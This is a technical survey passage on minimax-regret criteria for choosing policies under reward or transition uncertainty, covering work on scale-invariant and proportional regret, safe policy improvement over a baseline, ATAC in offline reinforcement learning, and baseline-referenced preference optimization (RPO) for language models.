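Designers can use the bound δ to decide when they have specified the rewards precisely enough. Regan and Boutilier begin with wide limits on the rewards and ask questions of the form "Is this reward at least b?", where b is the midpoint of the current range, so each answer halves the range. Someone who finds such numbers hard to judge can answer an equivalent question about whether a guaranteed outcome is better than a gamble.

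They compared two rules for choosing which reward to ask about next. "Halve largest gap" selects the reward with the widest range. "Current solution" multiplies the width of each reward's range by how often the agent's or the adversary's policy visits the corresponding state and action, and selects the reward with the largest product. This rule excludes rewards that neither policy would collect, since narrowing their ranges would not reduce the regret.

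Regan and Boutilier combined each rule with both the deviation and the absolute criterion. They tested the four combinations on 20 randomly generated processes and on a problem of dividing three units of computing resources between two servers whose demand changes. The table gives results for the deviation criterion with the "current solution" rule.

| | Random processes | Two servers |
|---|---|---|
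| States and actions | 10 and 5 | 90 and 10 |
| Combinations of state and action | 50 | 900 |
| Questions asked | Fewer than 100 on average | About 200 |
| Worst regret afterwards | 0 | Almost 0 |
| Questions per combination | Fewer than 2 | Fewer than 0.25 |

In the random processes, the agent found a nearly optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions and needed the rest to prove how good it was. The figure for the servers is less certain, because Regan and Boutilier used the fast approximation there.

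The deviation criterion clearly beat the absolute criterion on true regret, the loss under the reward function that generated the answers. After the first few questions, the combination in the table also guaranteed a higher payoff than the agents that maximized their guaranteed payoff. Regan and Boutilier attribute this to better questions. In the server problem, the deviation agent asked about 12% of the combinations of state and action, while the absolute agent using the same rule asked about 68%.

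Much of the absolute criterion's difficulty comes from how the random tests describe uncertainty. If each reward has its own range, every policy's return is lowest when all rewards are at the bottom of their ranges, so the upper limits don't affect the choice. A "no" answer to a question lowers only an upper limit, so the absolute agent keeps the same policy. The deviation agent can use that answer, because lowering the limit reduces what the adversary's policy could earn.

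The comparison under "halve largest gap" isolates the effect of the criterion better. That rule uses only the ranges, so both agents receive the same information and differ only in what they do with it. The deviation agent still had much lower true regret. But that agent minimizes the worst case of true regret, so this test favours it.

The questions left much of the reward function unknown. In the random processes, the total width of the ranges ended at 67.8% of its original value under the "current solution" rule and 15.6% under the other rule. Leaving these rewards unknown is efficient if the available policies stay the same. If they change, rewards that nobody asked about may start to matter. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) raises this problem for rules that combine the preferences of several stakeholders. A regret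 bound for one set of policies generally does not hold for another, so the paper estimates each stakeholder's weights directly.

The same paper also shows how to use regret to learn the weights themselves. Let the true weights u and the estimate v be lists of nonnegative numbers scaled to length 1, and treat every such list as an available option. The best option under u is u itself, with a value of 1, so the regret of v is 1 − u · v, which equals half the squared distance between u and v. A worst regret of ε²/2 therefore guarantees that v is within ε of u, and the estimate remains useful when the policies change.

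### Preparing more than one policy

Sometimes the true scenario becomes known just before the agent has to act, but too late to design a new policy. Rescue teams need time to train, and regulators may have to approve a treatment protocol in advance. Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, study how to prepare k policies and then use the one that suits the revealed scenario. Their objective is to minimize

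the maximum over scenarios s of the smallest regret in s among the k policies.

In the token example, the best single policy without randomization is Q, with a worst regret of 8. Preparing both P and Q reduces the worst regret to zero. Under the absolute criterion, the pair is no better than P alone, because both guarantee 10 and no policy earns more than that under the red hypothesis. Yet having Q available raises the return under the blue hypothesis from 30 to 100.

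Lutz and colleagues prove that finding even one best policy is NP-hard, so no known method solves all large cases efficiently. Their proof translates a logic puzzle into a planning problem. The agent visits one state for each variable and chooses "true" or "false". Each scenario represents one condition of the puzzle and gives a reward of 1 if some choice satisfies it. A policy has zero regret in every scenario only if its choices satisfy all the conditions, so finding such a policy would solve the puzzle. The proof concerns policies that do not randomize or remember past events, and its scenarios differ in what the actions do. The linear program described earlier is still enough for a short list of reward hypotheses when randomization is allowed.

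Their exact algorithm, KAPS, searches over ways to group the scenarios and over policies for each group. The table shows the worst regret of a single policy in four of their tests. KAPS proved its result optimal in each.

| Test | What is unknown | Optimal policy for the averaged scenario | Best policy designed for one scenario | KAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster rescue | Layout of the disaster area | 0.58 | 0.49 | **0.34** |
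| Taxi | Reliability of passengers | 35.4 | 21.3 | **12.5** |
| Cliff walking | Wind | 1.16 | 1.22 | **0.66** |
| Maintenance | Cost of labour and materials | 580 | **555** | **555** |

Hedging reduced the worst regret by 30% to 45% in the first three tests compared with the better of the two simple methods. It gave no improvement in the maintenance test, the closest of the four to uncertainty about rewards, because one of the policies designed for a single scenario was already the best compromise.

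Across all the benchmarks, adding a second policy brought the largest improvement, and it eliminated regret in a power-management problem and in a walk across a frozen lake with holes in unknown places. These results depend on learning the true scenario before choosing a policy. When the scenarios are reward hypotheses, the designers would have to answer at least enough questions to identify which prepared policy to use.

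### Arbitrary units and zero points

All these regret figures assume that a unit of reward means the same thing under every hypothesis, and often nothing justifies that assumption. If every policy runs for the same length of time, multiplying a reward function r by a positive number m and adding a constant b at every step does not change how it ranks policies. Someone who knows only how a person ranks policies therefore cannot tell r from m × r + b. If some policies could finish early, a positive b would favour longer runs and could change the ranking.

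Two changes to the example of P, Q and R show what can go wrong. The first counts a blue token as 1 instead of 10, as before, which divides every payoff in High by 10. The second shifts the zero point by adding 100 to every original payoff in Low, which gives (110, 30) for P, (102, 100) for Q and (106, 60) for R. The baseline criterion in the table uses the demonstrator who earned (1, 55), whose payoffs change in the same way.

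| Criterion | Original choice | High divided by 10 | 100 added to Low | Survives any change of units? | Survives any shift of zero? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | P | R | Q | No | No |
| Deviation | Q | R | Q | No | Yes |
| Relative | R | R | Q | Yes | No |
| Baseline | R | Q | R | No | Yes |

Neither change affects what the agent should do if it knows the scenario, yet no criterion in the table survives both in general.

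Under the baseline criterion, a claim that a policy is at least as good as the reference under every hypothesis remains true whatever units and zero points the designers use. A claim about how much better the policy is can become false when the units change. For example, dividing the second hypothesis's rewards by 10 changes R's margins over the demonstrator from 5 and 5 to 5 and 0.5, and Q's from 1 and 45 to 1 and 4.5. This moves the choice from R to Q, but every margin keeps its sign.

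The difficulty remains even when the analyst keeps careful track of units. Wilson (2023), in *On the Variation of Max Regret with Respect to the Scaling*, gives the example of a firm comparing two products by reputation and by profit per unit. Product A scores 20 for reputation and earns €2, and product B scores 44 and earns €1. The firm does not know exactly how to weight the two objectives, but it knows from an earlier answer that a euro of profit should get at least four times the weight of a point of reputation. The weights must add up to 1, as is common.

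| Unit of profit | Worst regret of A | Worst regret of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euros | 4 | **1** | B |
| Cents | **19.2** | 100 | A |

The firm converts the products and the earlier answer correctly, so both rows use the same information about its preferences. The choice changes because making the weights add up to 1 means something different in each unit. Under the most reputation-minded preferences, reputation gets 1/5 of the total weight when money is measured in euros and 25/26 when it is measured in cents.

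### Proportional regret

Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis, proposes a score that survives both changes. Its denominator is the range between the best and the worst policy:

proportional regret = (best return − policy's return) / (best return − worst return).

All three returns use the same reward function. Adding a constant to every return changes neither difference, and multiplying every return by a positive number multiplies both differences by that number. The score is 0 for an optimal policy and 1 for the worst possible one. Turner sets it to 0 if all policies earn the same return.

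If P, Q and R are the only options, the range is 10 − 2 = 8 in Low and 100 − 30 = 70 in High.

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional regret in Low | 0 / 8 = 0 | 8 / 8 = 1 | 4 / 8 = 0.5 |
| Proportional regret in High | 70 / 70 = 1 | 0 / 70 = 0 | 40 / 70 = 0.57 |
| **Worst** | 1 | 1 | **0.57** |

The choice is R, as under the relative criterion. If the agent could also ignore all tokens and earn nothing, the worst return would be zero under both hypotheses. Proportional regret would then equal 1 − f / z*, so the two criteria would always agree. Turner's score can be seen as a ratio that measures returns from that of the worst available policy instead of from the zero chosen by the designers.

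Turner also proves that no policy can do well if the agent cannot rule out a reward function r or its negation −r. Let V be a policy's return under r, and let the best and worst returns under r be B and W, with B greater than W. Negation reverses the order of the policies, so the best return under −r is −W and the worst is −B. The policy's proportional regret under −r is therefore

(−W − (−V)) / (−W − (−B)) = (V − W) / (B − W) = 1 − (B − V) / (B − W).

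The last fraction is the proportional regret under r. The two scores add up to 1, so at least one is 1/2 or more. Changing the units or zero point of −r makes no difference.

Suppose an agent can collect up to 10 red tokens, which are either all worth 1 or all worth −1. If it collects n of them, its proportional regret is (10 − n)/10 if they are worth 1 and n/10 if they are worth −1. Collecting 5 minimizes its worst-case regret, which is then 1/2. Under the same uncertainty, an agent using the absolute criterion collects none, and one using the baseline criterion collects as many as the demonstrator did.

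As well as deliberately opposed pairs, the result covers the case where the designers know only that the reward in every state lies between the same two limits a and b. The permitted set then contains the reversal of every function in it, because replacing each reward r(s) with a + b − r(s) keeps it between the limits and reverses the ranking of policies. Knowing more than the limits may not be enough to avoid the bound. For example, knowing that red tokens are good hardly helps if blue tokens might matter far more and could be good or bad.

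The loss can exceed this minimum of one half. Suppose the agent must enter one of n rooms and stay there, and only one room, unknown to the agent, gives any reward. Its best policy is to choose a room uniformly at random, which gives an expected proportional regret of 1 − 1/n, or two thirds with three rooms.

Correcting the agent's policy can reduce the loss. Turner considers a supervisor who, after t steps, gives the agent the optimal policy for the true reward function. If the agent can always return to its starting state within k steps, its worst proportional regret is at most 1 − γ^(t + k), where γ is the discount factor per step. With γ = 0.99 and t = k = 10, the bound is about 0.18. The bound assumes that the supervisor can impose any policy, which Turner calls optimistic. It does not apply if the agent must make an irreversible choice before the correction arrives.

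The main objection to proportional regret is that it ignores the size of the stakes, which may be real information. Suppose each red token is worth $1 if good but −$9 if harmful. An agent that collects n tokens then has a regret of 10 − n dollars if they are good and 9n dollars if they are harmful, so the deviation criterion leads it to collect one. Proportional regret still leads it to collect five, because dividing by the range removes the factor of nine. Discarding that factor makes sense if it reflects an arbitrary choice of units, but not if harm really is nine times as important as benefit.

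### Wilson's four denominators

Other denominators also work under both changes. *Scale-Invariant Variations of Max Regret* (Wilson, 2024) introduced the approach for choosing between options with several objectives. *Two Families of Scale-Invariant Regret, and their Monotonicity Properties* (Wilson, 2025) extended it to two general families. One family divides an option's regret by a summary of all the options' regrets, such as their average or maximum. The other divides it by the regret of an imaginary option, built by combining the options' scores on each objective separately.

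The four original denominators differ when the true reward may be a mixture of hypotheses. We can treat the returns under the red and blue hypotheses as two objectives. The lowest red and blue scores on the menu make an imaginary worst option (2, 30), and the highest make an imaginary best option (10, 100). The last two columns show R's regret divided by each denominator for two mixtures.

| Name | Denominator | Half red, half blue | 90% red, 10% blue |
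|---|---|---|---|
| D0 | Optimum minus the average over the menu | 18 / 16.3 = 1.10 | 0.6 / 0.27 = 2.25 |
| D1 | Optimum minus the worst option | 18 / 31 = 0.58 | 0.6 / 0.6 = 1 |
| D2 | Optimum minus the imaginary worst option | 18 / 35 = 0.51 | 0.6 / 7.2 = 0.08 |
| D3 | Imaginary best option minus imaginary worst option | 18 / 39 = 0.46 | 0.6 / 14.2 = 0.04 |

D1 is Turner's range applied to a fixed list of options. The last column shows a weakness in D1. With 90% of the weight on red, P earns 12, Q earns 11.8 and R earns 11.4. R is only 0.6 below the best option, but D1 gives it a score of 1 because it is the worst of the three. P and Q each score 1 under one of the pure hypotheses, so once mixtures are possible, all three options tie and D1 can't choose between them. Checking only the pure hypotheses is enough to find the worst case under the absolute, deviation and relative criteria, but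 not under D1.

It still works for D2 and D3. R's worst score under both is 0.57, at pure blue, while P and Q each reach 1, so R is the choice. In the example of the two products, A's worst score is 0.83 under D2 and 0.71 under D3, while B's is 1 under both. The firm would therefore choose A whether it counted in euros or cents. D1 can't be used to choose between the products, because with only two options whichever is worse always scores 1.

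Wilson also checks two conditions. An option's score should not get worse when that option improves or when its rivals get worse. D1 and D2 always meet these conditions. D0 does too, except that when the best option gets worse, an option with above-average regret can receive a higher, and therefore worse, score.

D3 can fail when another option gets worse. Suppose red and blue have equal weights and P's red return falls from 10 to 6. Q is still the best option and R has not changed, but the imaginary best option falls from (10, 100) to (6, 100), so R's score rises from 0.46 to 0.49.

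### What the repairs cost in menu dependence

Under the deviation criterion, adding an option can change the ranking of the others only if the new option is strictly the best in some scenario. Dividing by a range lets bad options affect the ranking too. Wilson warned in 2023 that adding a very poor alternative can greatly affect any such normalization.

Suppose the menu also includes W, which pays 5 in Low and 50 in High. W lies within the existing range in both scenarios, so R remains the choice under proportional regret. If W's payoff in Low then drops to −10, the range in Low grows from 8 to 20. Q's worst score falls from 1 to 0.4, while R's stays at 0.57 because it comes from High, so the choice switches to Q. The switch happens even though R beats W in both scenarios before and after the change, so nobody would have chosen W. Wilson's conditions allow this switch. They guarantee that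 a worse W does not raise another option's score under D1, but it can still lower one score more than another.

In a Markov decision process, the worst policy can be far worse than any a designer would consider. Giving a robot a stronger arm increases the damage it could do, which widens the range between the best and worst policies under a reward hypothesis that values fragile objects. Every ordinary shortfall under that hypothesis then counts for less because it is a smaller fraction of that range, even if the robot would never use the extra strength.

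| Score | Added options that can reorder the others |
|---|---|
| Absolute, or margin over a fixed baseline | None |
| Deviation or relative | One that is the best under some hypothesis |
| Proportional regret, or D1 | One that is the best or the worst under some hypothesis |
| D2 | One that is the best under some hypothesis or the lowest on some objective |
| D3 | One that is the best under some hypothesis, or the highest or lowest on some objective |
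| D0 | Almost any, including an exact copy |

Listing a policy more than once can change the choice under D0 because it changes the average. If only the two pure hypotheses are possible, R has the best worst-case score under D0, at 1.09. Listing Q three times moves the averages towards Q's returns. Q's worst-case score is then 1.43 and R's is 1.82, so D0 favours Q, even though the agent has no new options.

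*Best utility normalisation method to date?*, a forum post about combining several utility functions, offers a way to avoid the problem with copies. Its "random dictator" policy draws one of the functions at random and maximizes it. Suppose each shortfall is divided by the gap between the optimum and the random dictator's return. If red and blue are equally likely, the random dictator follows P and Q half the time each, for returns of (6, 65), so the gaps are 4 and 35. R is again the choice, with a worst score of 1.14 against 2 for both P and Q. Copies have no effect, and neither does W, because the random dictator never chooses it. But the result depends on the probabilities, which worst-case criteria are meant to do without. If red has a 90% chance, the choice moves to P.

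Menu dependence is avoidable if two fixed policies set the zero point and the unit. For example, the lower reference could be a policy that does nothing and earns (0, 0), and the upper reference a policy that earns (4, 45). Under each hypothesis, an option's score is its margin over the lower reference divided by the gap between the two references. The worst scores are 0.67 for P, 0.5 for Q and 1.33 for R, so R is the choice. Changes of units and zero points cancel out, and adding T or W does not affect the ranking of P, Q and R. But the upper reference must beat the lower one under every hypothesis, which is impossible for any pair of policies if the agent considers both a reward function and its negation possible.

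## A policy already in use as benchmark, 2016 to 2026

A hospital, shop or investor with a working policy usually asks first whether a new policy could do worse. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016) built a method around this question in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*. They call a policy safe if its true return is at least as high as that of the baseline, the policy already in use.

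Their agent knows the reward function but has to estimate from records how its actions change the world. For each state and action, it has estimated probabilities for the next state and a limit e on the total error in them. A scenario ξ is any set of transition probabilities within these limits. Writing ρ(π, ξ) for the return of policy π in scenario ξ, and π_B for the baseline policy, they

choose π to maximize the minimum over ξ of ρ(π, ξ) − ρ(π_B, ξ).

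This is the baseline criterion, which Petrik and colleagues call minimizing robust baseline regret.

The limit e is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples. With 36 states and 4 actions, an action must be sampled 17 times in a state before the formula rules out any transition probabilities at 95% confidence. Reducing e to a tenth of its maximum takes about 1,650 samples. A new policy therefore often has to compare well with the existing one across a wide set of scenarios.

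### One scenario for both policies

The standard test accepts a new policy only if its worst return is at least as high as the baseline's best return. The two returns may come from different scenarios, even though only one scenario can be true. Petrik and colleagues illustrate the problem with a process in which the model is exact in one state and very uncertain in another. The baseline makes a small mistake in the first state and acts optimally in the second. The optimal policy differs only in correcting that mistake.

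| | Good scenario | Bad scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy | 11 | −9 |
| Baseline policy | 10 | −10 |
| Difference | 1 | 1 |

The standard test compares −9 with +10 and rejects the optimal policy. The baseline would fail the same test against itself, since −10 is below +10. The baseline criterion compares the policies within each scenario, where the optimal policy is always better by 1, and accepts it. The absolute criterion also prefers the optimal policy, because −9 is better than −10. The fault in the standard test is its acceptance threshold, and changing the numbers can make the resulting loss arbitrarily large.

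### The guarantee and its cost

If the true scenario is in the set, the chosen policy is safe, meaning that its true return is at least the baseline's. As with a demonstrator, the agent can always copy the baseline, so the best worst-case margin cannot be negative. The chosen policy's true margin is at least as large as its worst-case margin, so it cannot be negative either.

A similar argument limits how far the chosen policy can fall short of the optimal policy for the true scenario, π*. The chosen policy's true margin over the baseline is no smaller than its worst-case margin, which is no smaller than that of π*. Hence

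loss ≤ true margin of π* − worst-case margin of π*.

In the example both margins are 1, so the loss is zero. Petrik and colleagues go on to derive a more explicit bound:

loss ≤ the smaller of 2γR_max / (1 − γ)² × (ē(π*) + ē(π_B)) and the baseline's own loss.

Here γ is the discount factor, R_max is the largest possible size of a reward, and ē(π) is the average error limit over the places that policy π visits. They show that the bound is tight, but it is often uninformative. With γ = 0.9, the factor before the errors is 180 R_max, while no two returns can differ by more than 20 R_max. The first term therefore helps only if the two average errors sum to less than about 0.11.

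The explicit bound also gives up the method's main advantage, because it limits the errors for π* and the baseline separately, as though they could occur in different scenarios. Petrik and colleagues therefore obtain the same bound for the standard test, even though that test can lose far more.

The best policy may have to randomize. In another example, the baseline earns 2 in one scenario and 1 in the other, and the agent can choose between two better actions.

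| Choice | Returns | Margins over baseline | Worst margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| First action | 3, 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Second action | 2, 2 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Each with probability 1/2 | 2.5, 1.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | **0.5** |

Neither action alone guarantees any improvement, but an even mixture guarantees 0.5.

Solving the problem exactly is NP-hard. Even finding the worst scenario for one given policy is NP-hard, because a single set of transition probabilities has to make the new policy do badly and the baseline do well. The problem becomes easy if the agent knows exactly where the baseline's actions lead. The baseline's return is then the same in every scenario, so subtracting it doesn't change which policy is best, and the problem reduces to the absolute criterion, which efficient methods can handle.

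Petrik and colleagues use this special case as an approximation in their practical algorithm, which sets the error limit to zero for every action the baseline would take. They argue that running the baseline usually produces plenty of data about those actions, and that errors in them often affect both policies alike. But the true scenario may lie outside the smaller set, and then the proof of safety no longer applies.

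### From transitions to rewards

Petrik and colleagues call the extension to estimated rewards straightforward. The safety proof and the first bound on the loss apply unchanged to reward hypotheses, because they require only that the true scenario be in the set and the baseline be among the available policies. The explicit bound does not apply, because its factor measures how errors in transition probabilities accumulate over time.

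If only the reward is in doubt, the computation becomes easier because returns are linear in the unknown quantities. A linear program like LPAL's can then find the best policy for a list of hypotheses or for separate ranges of rewards. However, the practical algorithm loses its main justification, because running a policy shows only where its actions lead. To learn which reward hypothesis is true, someone must also record rewards or preferences.

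The standard test works even worse with uncertain rewards than with uncertain transitions. Suppose the baseline in the token example earns 4 under the red hypothesis and 45 under the blue one, while policy R earns 6 and 60. R is better under both, but it fails the test because its worst return, 6, is below the baseline's best return, 45. If the designers count each blue token as 1 instead of 10, the baseline earns 4 and 4.5, R earns 6 under both hypotheses, and R passes. The test compares returns under different reward functions, so its result depends on the units of those functions, whereas the sign of a margin does not.

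### Staying with the baseline where the model is poor

Reward ranges also show why the agent follows the baseline in some places and departs from it in others. Suppose each reward lies within w(s, a) of its estimate. Let x(s, a) be the agent's expected discounted visits to a state-action pair, and x_B(s, a) the baseline's. The agent's worst margin is then

estimated margin − the sum over s and a of w(s, a) × |x(s, a) − x_B(s, a)|.

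As with a demonstrator's feature totals, uncertainty about a reward adds no penalty where the agent matches the baseline, and the penalty for departing from the baseline is largest where w is large. Under the absolute criterion, the penalty is w(s, a) × x(s, a), which penalizes every visit to a state-action pair with an uncertain reward, whether or not the baseline also visits it.

For example, suppose an agent works at two sites. At the first, the baseline's action is known to earn exactly 5 and a new action exactly 7. At the second, the baseline's action earns between 0 and 10, and a new action earns between 2 and 6, independently of each other.

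| Where the agent uses the new action | Total return | Worst return | Worst margin over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 5 to 15 | 5 | 0 |
| First site only | 7 to 17 | 7 | **2** |
| Second site only | 7 to 11 | 7 | −8 |
| Both sites | 9 to 13 | **9** | −6 |

The absolute criterion selects the new action at both sites, while the baseline criterion selects it only at the first. The standard test would keep the baseline at both, because none of the worst returns reaches the baseline's best return of 15. Petrik and colleagues likewise criticize earlier methods for either adopting a whole new policy or changing nothing.

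Following the baseline can be risky. At the second site, the agent stays with an action that may earn nothing, although another action guarantees 2.

Petrik and colleagues tested their practical algorithm on a grid of 12 columns and 3 rows that represents customers using a website. The columns are stages of a visit, and the rows are more complex traits such as satisfaction. The baseline was the best policy that ignores the rows. Averaged over 40 runs, the practical algorithm clearly beat the other methods when there were few samples. An agent that treated the estimated model as correct could do much worse than the baseline. The samples came from a random policy, so the algorithm did well even without extra data about the baseline's actions.

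In the second test, an agent buys energy, stores it in a battery and sells it. The agent knows how the battery works but has to learn how prices move among ten levels, and it sees low prices more often than high ones. The baseline groups the ten levels into three. Over five runs, the practical algorithm gave the best results in most cases by mixing the baseline with an improved policy. Both baselines were deliberately simplified, which left more room for improvement than a carefully tuned policy would.

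### Relative pessimism in offline learning

Petrik and colleagues' method needs an explicit model of the process, but Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022) make the same comparison without one in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from recorded states, actions and rewards without trying actions itself. The benchmark is the behaviour policy, which produced the records.

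Their method, ATAC, trains two neural networks against each other. The actor is the new policy. The critic, f(s, a), estimates the total reward that follows from taking action a in state s, and it plays the part of the scenario. Let L(π, f) be the average, over the recorded states, of the critic's value for the actor's action minus its value for the recorded action. Let E(π, f) measure how badly the critic contradicts the data. It is zero if the critic's value for each recorded action equals the reward plus the discounted value of what follows. For each policy π, the critic minimizes

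L(π, f) + β E(π, f),

and the actor looks for the policy with the highest L under the resulting critic. A small β lets the critic largely ignore the recorded rewards, while a large β forces it to respect them.

Cheng and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is no worse than the behaviour policy for any β of zero or more. One possible critic is the policy's true value function, which is consistent with the data, so its total is just its L. This equals the policy's true margin up to a constant factor. The minimizing critic cannot have a higher total, so the actor's score never exceeds that scaled margin. The behaviour policy scores zero under every critic, so the best policy scores at least zero and its true margin is also at least zero. The proof assumes unlimited data, a class of critics that contains the true value functions, and an actor that can reproduce the behaviour policy. With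 limited data, the guarantee has an extra error term that grows with β.

At β = 0 the rewards do not affect the critic, and imitating the behaviour policy is safest, as in the earlier case of a demonstrator and features of unknown sign. A user can therefore start at zero and raise β until performance drops. Cheng and colleagues call this approach relative pessimism. Absolute pessimism, which maximizes a cautious estimate of the policy's own return, fails at β = 0 and improves on the behaviour policy only if β is well chosen.

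They compared ATAC with an otherwise similar absolute version on 24 datasets from simulated robots, tuning β separately for each version. The table gives the median score of the final policy over 10 runs for six of the datasets.

| Robot and data | Behaviour policy | Relative | Absolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium and expert | 64.7 | **111.9** | 46.5 |
| Half-cheetah, medium and expert | 64.3 | **94.8** | 39.7 |
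| Walker, medium | 62.0 | 89.6 | 89.6 |
| Hopper, medium | 44.2 | 85.6 | **94.8** |
| Hand with pen, expert | 105.7 | **136.2** | 97.7 |
| Hand with pen, human | **207.8** | 53.1 | 61.7 |

The relative version scored higher on 17 datasets, the absolute version on 5, and they tied on 2. The guarantee failed on the eight datasets recorded from people or from copies of their behaviour, where both versions did worse than the behaviour policy. Of the other sixteen, the relative version did worse than that policy on two, by about two points at most, and the absolute version on six.

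Cheng and colleagues suspect that the human data violate one of the proof's assumptions. People may act on what happened earlier, while the actor sees only the current state and so cannot reproduce their behaviour. If so, the baseline is not among the policies the actor can choose from, and the margin is no longer guaranteed to be at least zero. Petrik and colleagues' method would lose its guarantee in the same way if the agent could not carry out the policy already in use.

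*Optimization Solution Functions as Deterministic Policies for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds relative pessimism to a method whose protection against overestimated values holds only near the ideal parameter settings.

### Reference answers for language models

Developers often train language models on human comparisons. A person sees two answers to a prompt and picks the better one, and the developers look for a reward function r that explains the choices. Under the widely used Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers answer a to answer a₀ is

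1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(a₀)))).

The predicted choice between two answers depends only on the difference between their rewards. Rewards of 2 and 1 imply that people choose the first answer 73% of the time, and so do rewards of 102 and 101. Comparisons therefore can't determine the constant added to all the rewards for a prompt. These unknown constants can change what the absolute criterion selects, as a fee paid under only one hypothesis can. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) therefore subtract the reward of a baseline answer to the same prompt in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, which cancels the constant.

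The Bradley–Terry model also removes the problem of arbitrary units. Multiplying both rewards by ten would raise the predicted 73% to more than 99.99%, so the two scales can be distinguished using the data. If the model describes people's choices correctly, a margin of 1 therefore means the same under every hypothesis.

Liu and colleagues want to prevent overoptimization, in which a language model learns to give answers that the estimated reward function overrates. They choose the policy π that maximizes the minimum over r of

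η × average of [r(x, a) − r(x, a₀) − β × KL] + loss(r).

Here x is a prompt, a is the policy's answer and a₀ is the baseline's. The loss is large if the reward function r predicts the recorded comparisons badly, which penalizes an adversary for choosing an implausible r. KL measures how far the policy has moved from its starting model, and η and β are weights. The method thus has two reference policies, which need not be the same. The baseline supplies the benchmark, and the policy must not move too far from the starting model.

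This worst-case problem turns into a simple training rule. Under certain conditions on the reward functions, one can let the adversary choose r first. The best reply π_r then multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β) and divides by a total Z so that the probabilities add up to 1. Its value, after the KL penalty, is β log Z. Subtracting the baseline's reward gives

β log Z − r(a₀) = −β log(π_r(a₀) / π_ref(a₀)),

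where π_ref is the starting model. Minimizing this quantity makes the baseline's answers more probable. It is the usual loss for training a model to imitate given answers, apart from a constant. Subtracting a benchmark has become an instruction to imitate it.

The remaining term is the loss from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Liu and colleagues call the combination regularized preference optimization (RPO). They illustrate the difference with three answers and one comparison, in which a person preferred the first answer to the second. The last column follows from their figures.

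| | First | Second | Third | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | |
| Starting model | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0.675 |
| A possible DPO result | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.5 |
| RPO | 100% | 0% | 0% | **1** |

The DPO loss drives the second answer's probability to zero but does not determine how to divide the remaining probability among the other answers. Half of it may go to the third answer, which nobody compared with anything, and this would make the model worse than it was before training. The imitation term in RPO moves all the probability to the preferred answer.

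Liu and colleagues also bound the policy's shortfall against any chosen target policy. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons and grows if the data contain little information about how the target differs from the baseline. If the target is the baseline itself, the part of the bound that depends on this difference is zero, which resembles the safety guarantee of Petrik and colleagues. But the bound contains the factor (1 + exp(R))², where R is the largest possible reward. At R = 5 this factor exceeds 22,000, so the bound is too loose to be very informative for datasets of ordinary size.

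In experiments with two series of models of about 7 billion parameters, the baseline was the set of preferred answers in the training data, which is a selection of good answers rather than a policy in use. GPT-4 judged RPO better than DPO in 56% of 150 comparisons for one series and 54% for the other. The sampling error with 150 comparisons is about 4 percentage points, so these results are weak evidence. On a test with 805 prompts, the win rate against a version of GPT-4 was 21.0% for RPO and 17.3% for DPO in the first series, and 13.9% and 13.7% in the second. The experiments show a modest benefit from adding the imitation term, but they do not show that preferred answers are a better benchmark than, say, the starting model's own answers.

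*Self-Play with Adversarial Critic* (2024) applies an adversarial critic to language models, with a weight that works like β in ATAC. A single round of the method is the same as DPO at one extreme of the weight, and the method becomes adversarial imitation at the other, which the paper describes as an extension of Syed and Schapire's method.

Some later work does not subtract a benchmark. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) uses the formula μ − σ²/(2β), which scores each answer by the mean and variance of its own reward. Applying the same formula to the difference from a reference answer can reverse the ranking. Suppose β = 1 and the reference answer's reward has mean 0 and variance 4. Answer X's reward is always 0.5 higher than the reference's. Answer Y's reward also has mean 0.5, but its variance is 1 and it is independent of the reference's. Scored on their own rewards,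 X gets −1.5 and Y gets 0, so Y ranks higher. Scored on the difference from the reference, X gets 0.5 and Y gets −2, so X ranks higher.

| Answer | Score from its own reward | Score from the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 − 4/2 = −2 | 0 |
| X | 0.5 − 4/2 = −1.5 | **0.5** |
| Y | 0.5 − 1/2 = **0** | 0.5 − 5/2 = −2 |

Y has the higher worst-case reward because its reward is less uncertain, but X has the higher worst-case improvement over the reference. X shares all its uncertainty with the reference, so that uncertainty cancels out of the difference, and X is certain to do better than the reference.

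### Should the benchmark vary with the scenario?

A baseline policy is fixed, but its return varies by scenario. The standard test replaces those returns with the highest one. Liu and Seiler (2025), in *Robust Regret Control with Uncertainty-Dependent Baseline*, study a similar choice in control theory, the design of rules for steering machines and other systems. Their baseline is an ideal controller that knows every future disturbance, not a policy in use. They compare a fixed version, whose cost they calculate for the best-guess system, with a varying version, whose cost they calculate for the actual system. The varying version is the scenario optimum, expressed as a cost instead of a return.

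In their example, the next state is (0.5 + 0.9Δ) times the current state, plus 5 times the disturbance, plus the control. The cost, summed over time, is three times the square of the state plus the square of the control. The unknown Δ lies between −1 and 1, and the best guess is 0.

| Design | Benchmark | Values of Δ considered | Regret level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Fixed | 0 only | 0.94 |
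| Robust | Fixed | −1 to 1 | 3.15 |
| Robust | Varying | −1 to 1 | 3.75 |

The regret level is the square root of the largest excess cost over the benchmark, among all disturbances whose squares add up to 1. The last design's level of 3.75 is measured against a different benchmark from the second design's, so it does not mean that the last design performs worse.

A calculation from the same equations shows how a fixed benchmark can mislead. If the disturbance changes sign at every step, the ideal controller's cost is about 14.3 at Δ = 0 but only 8.6 at Δ = 1, so the fixed benchmark leaves out 5.7 of avoidable cost when Δ is 1. If the disturbance is steady, the ideal costs are 23.1 and 23.7, so the fixed benchmark counts 0.6 of unavoidable cost as avoidable.

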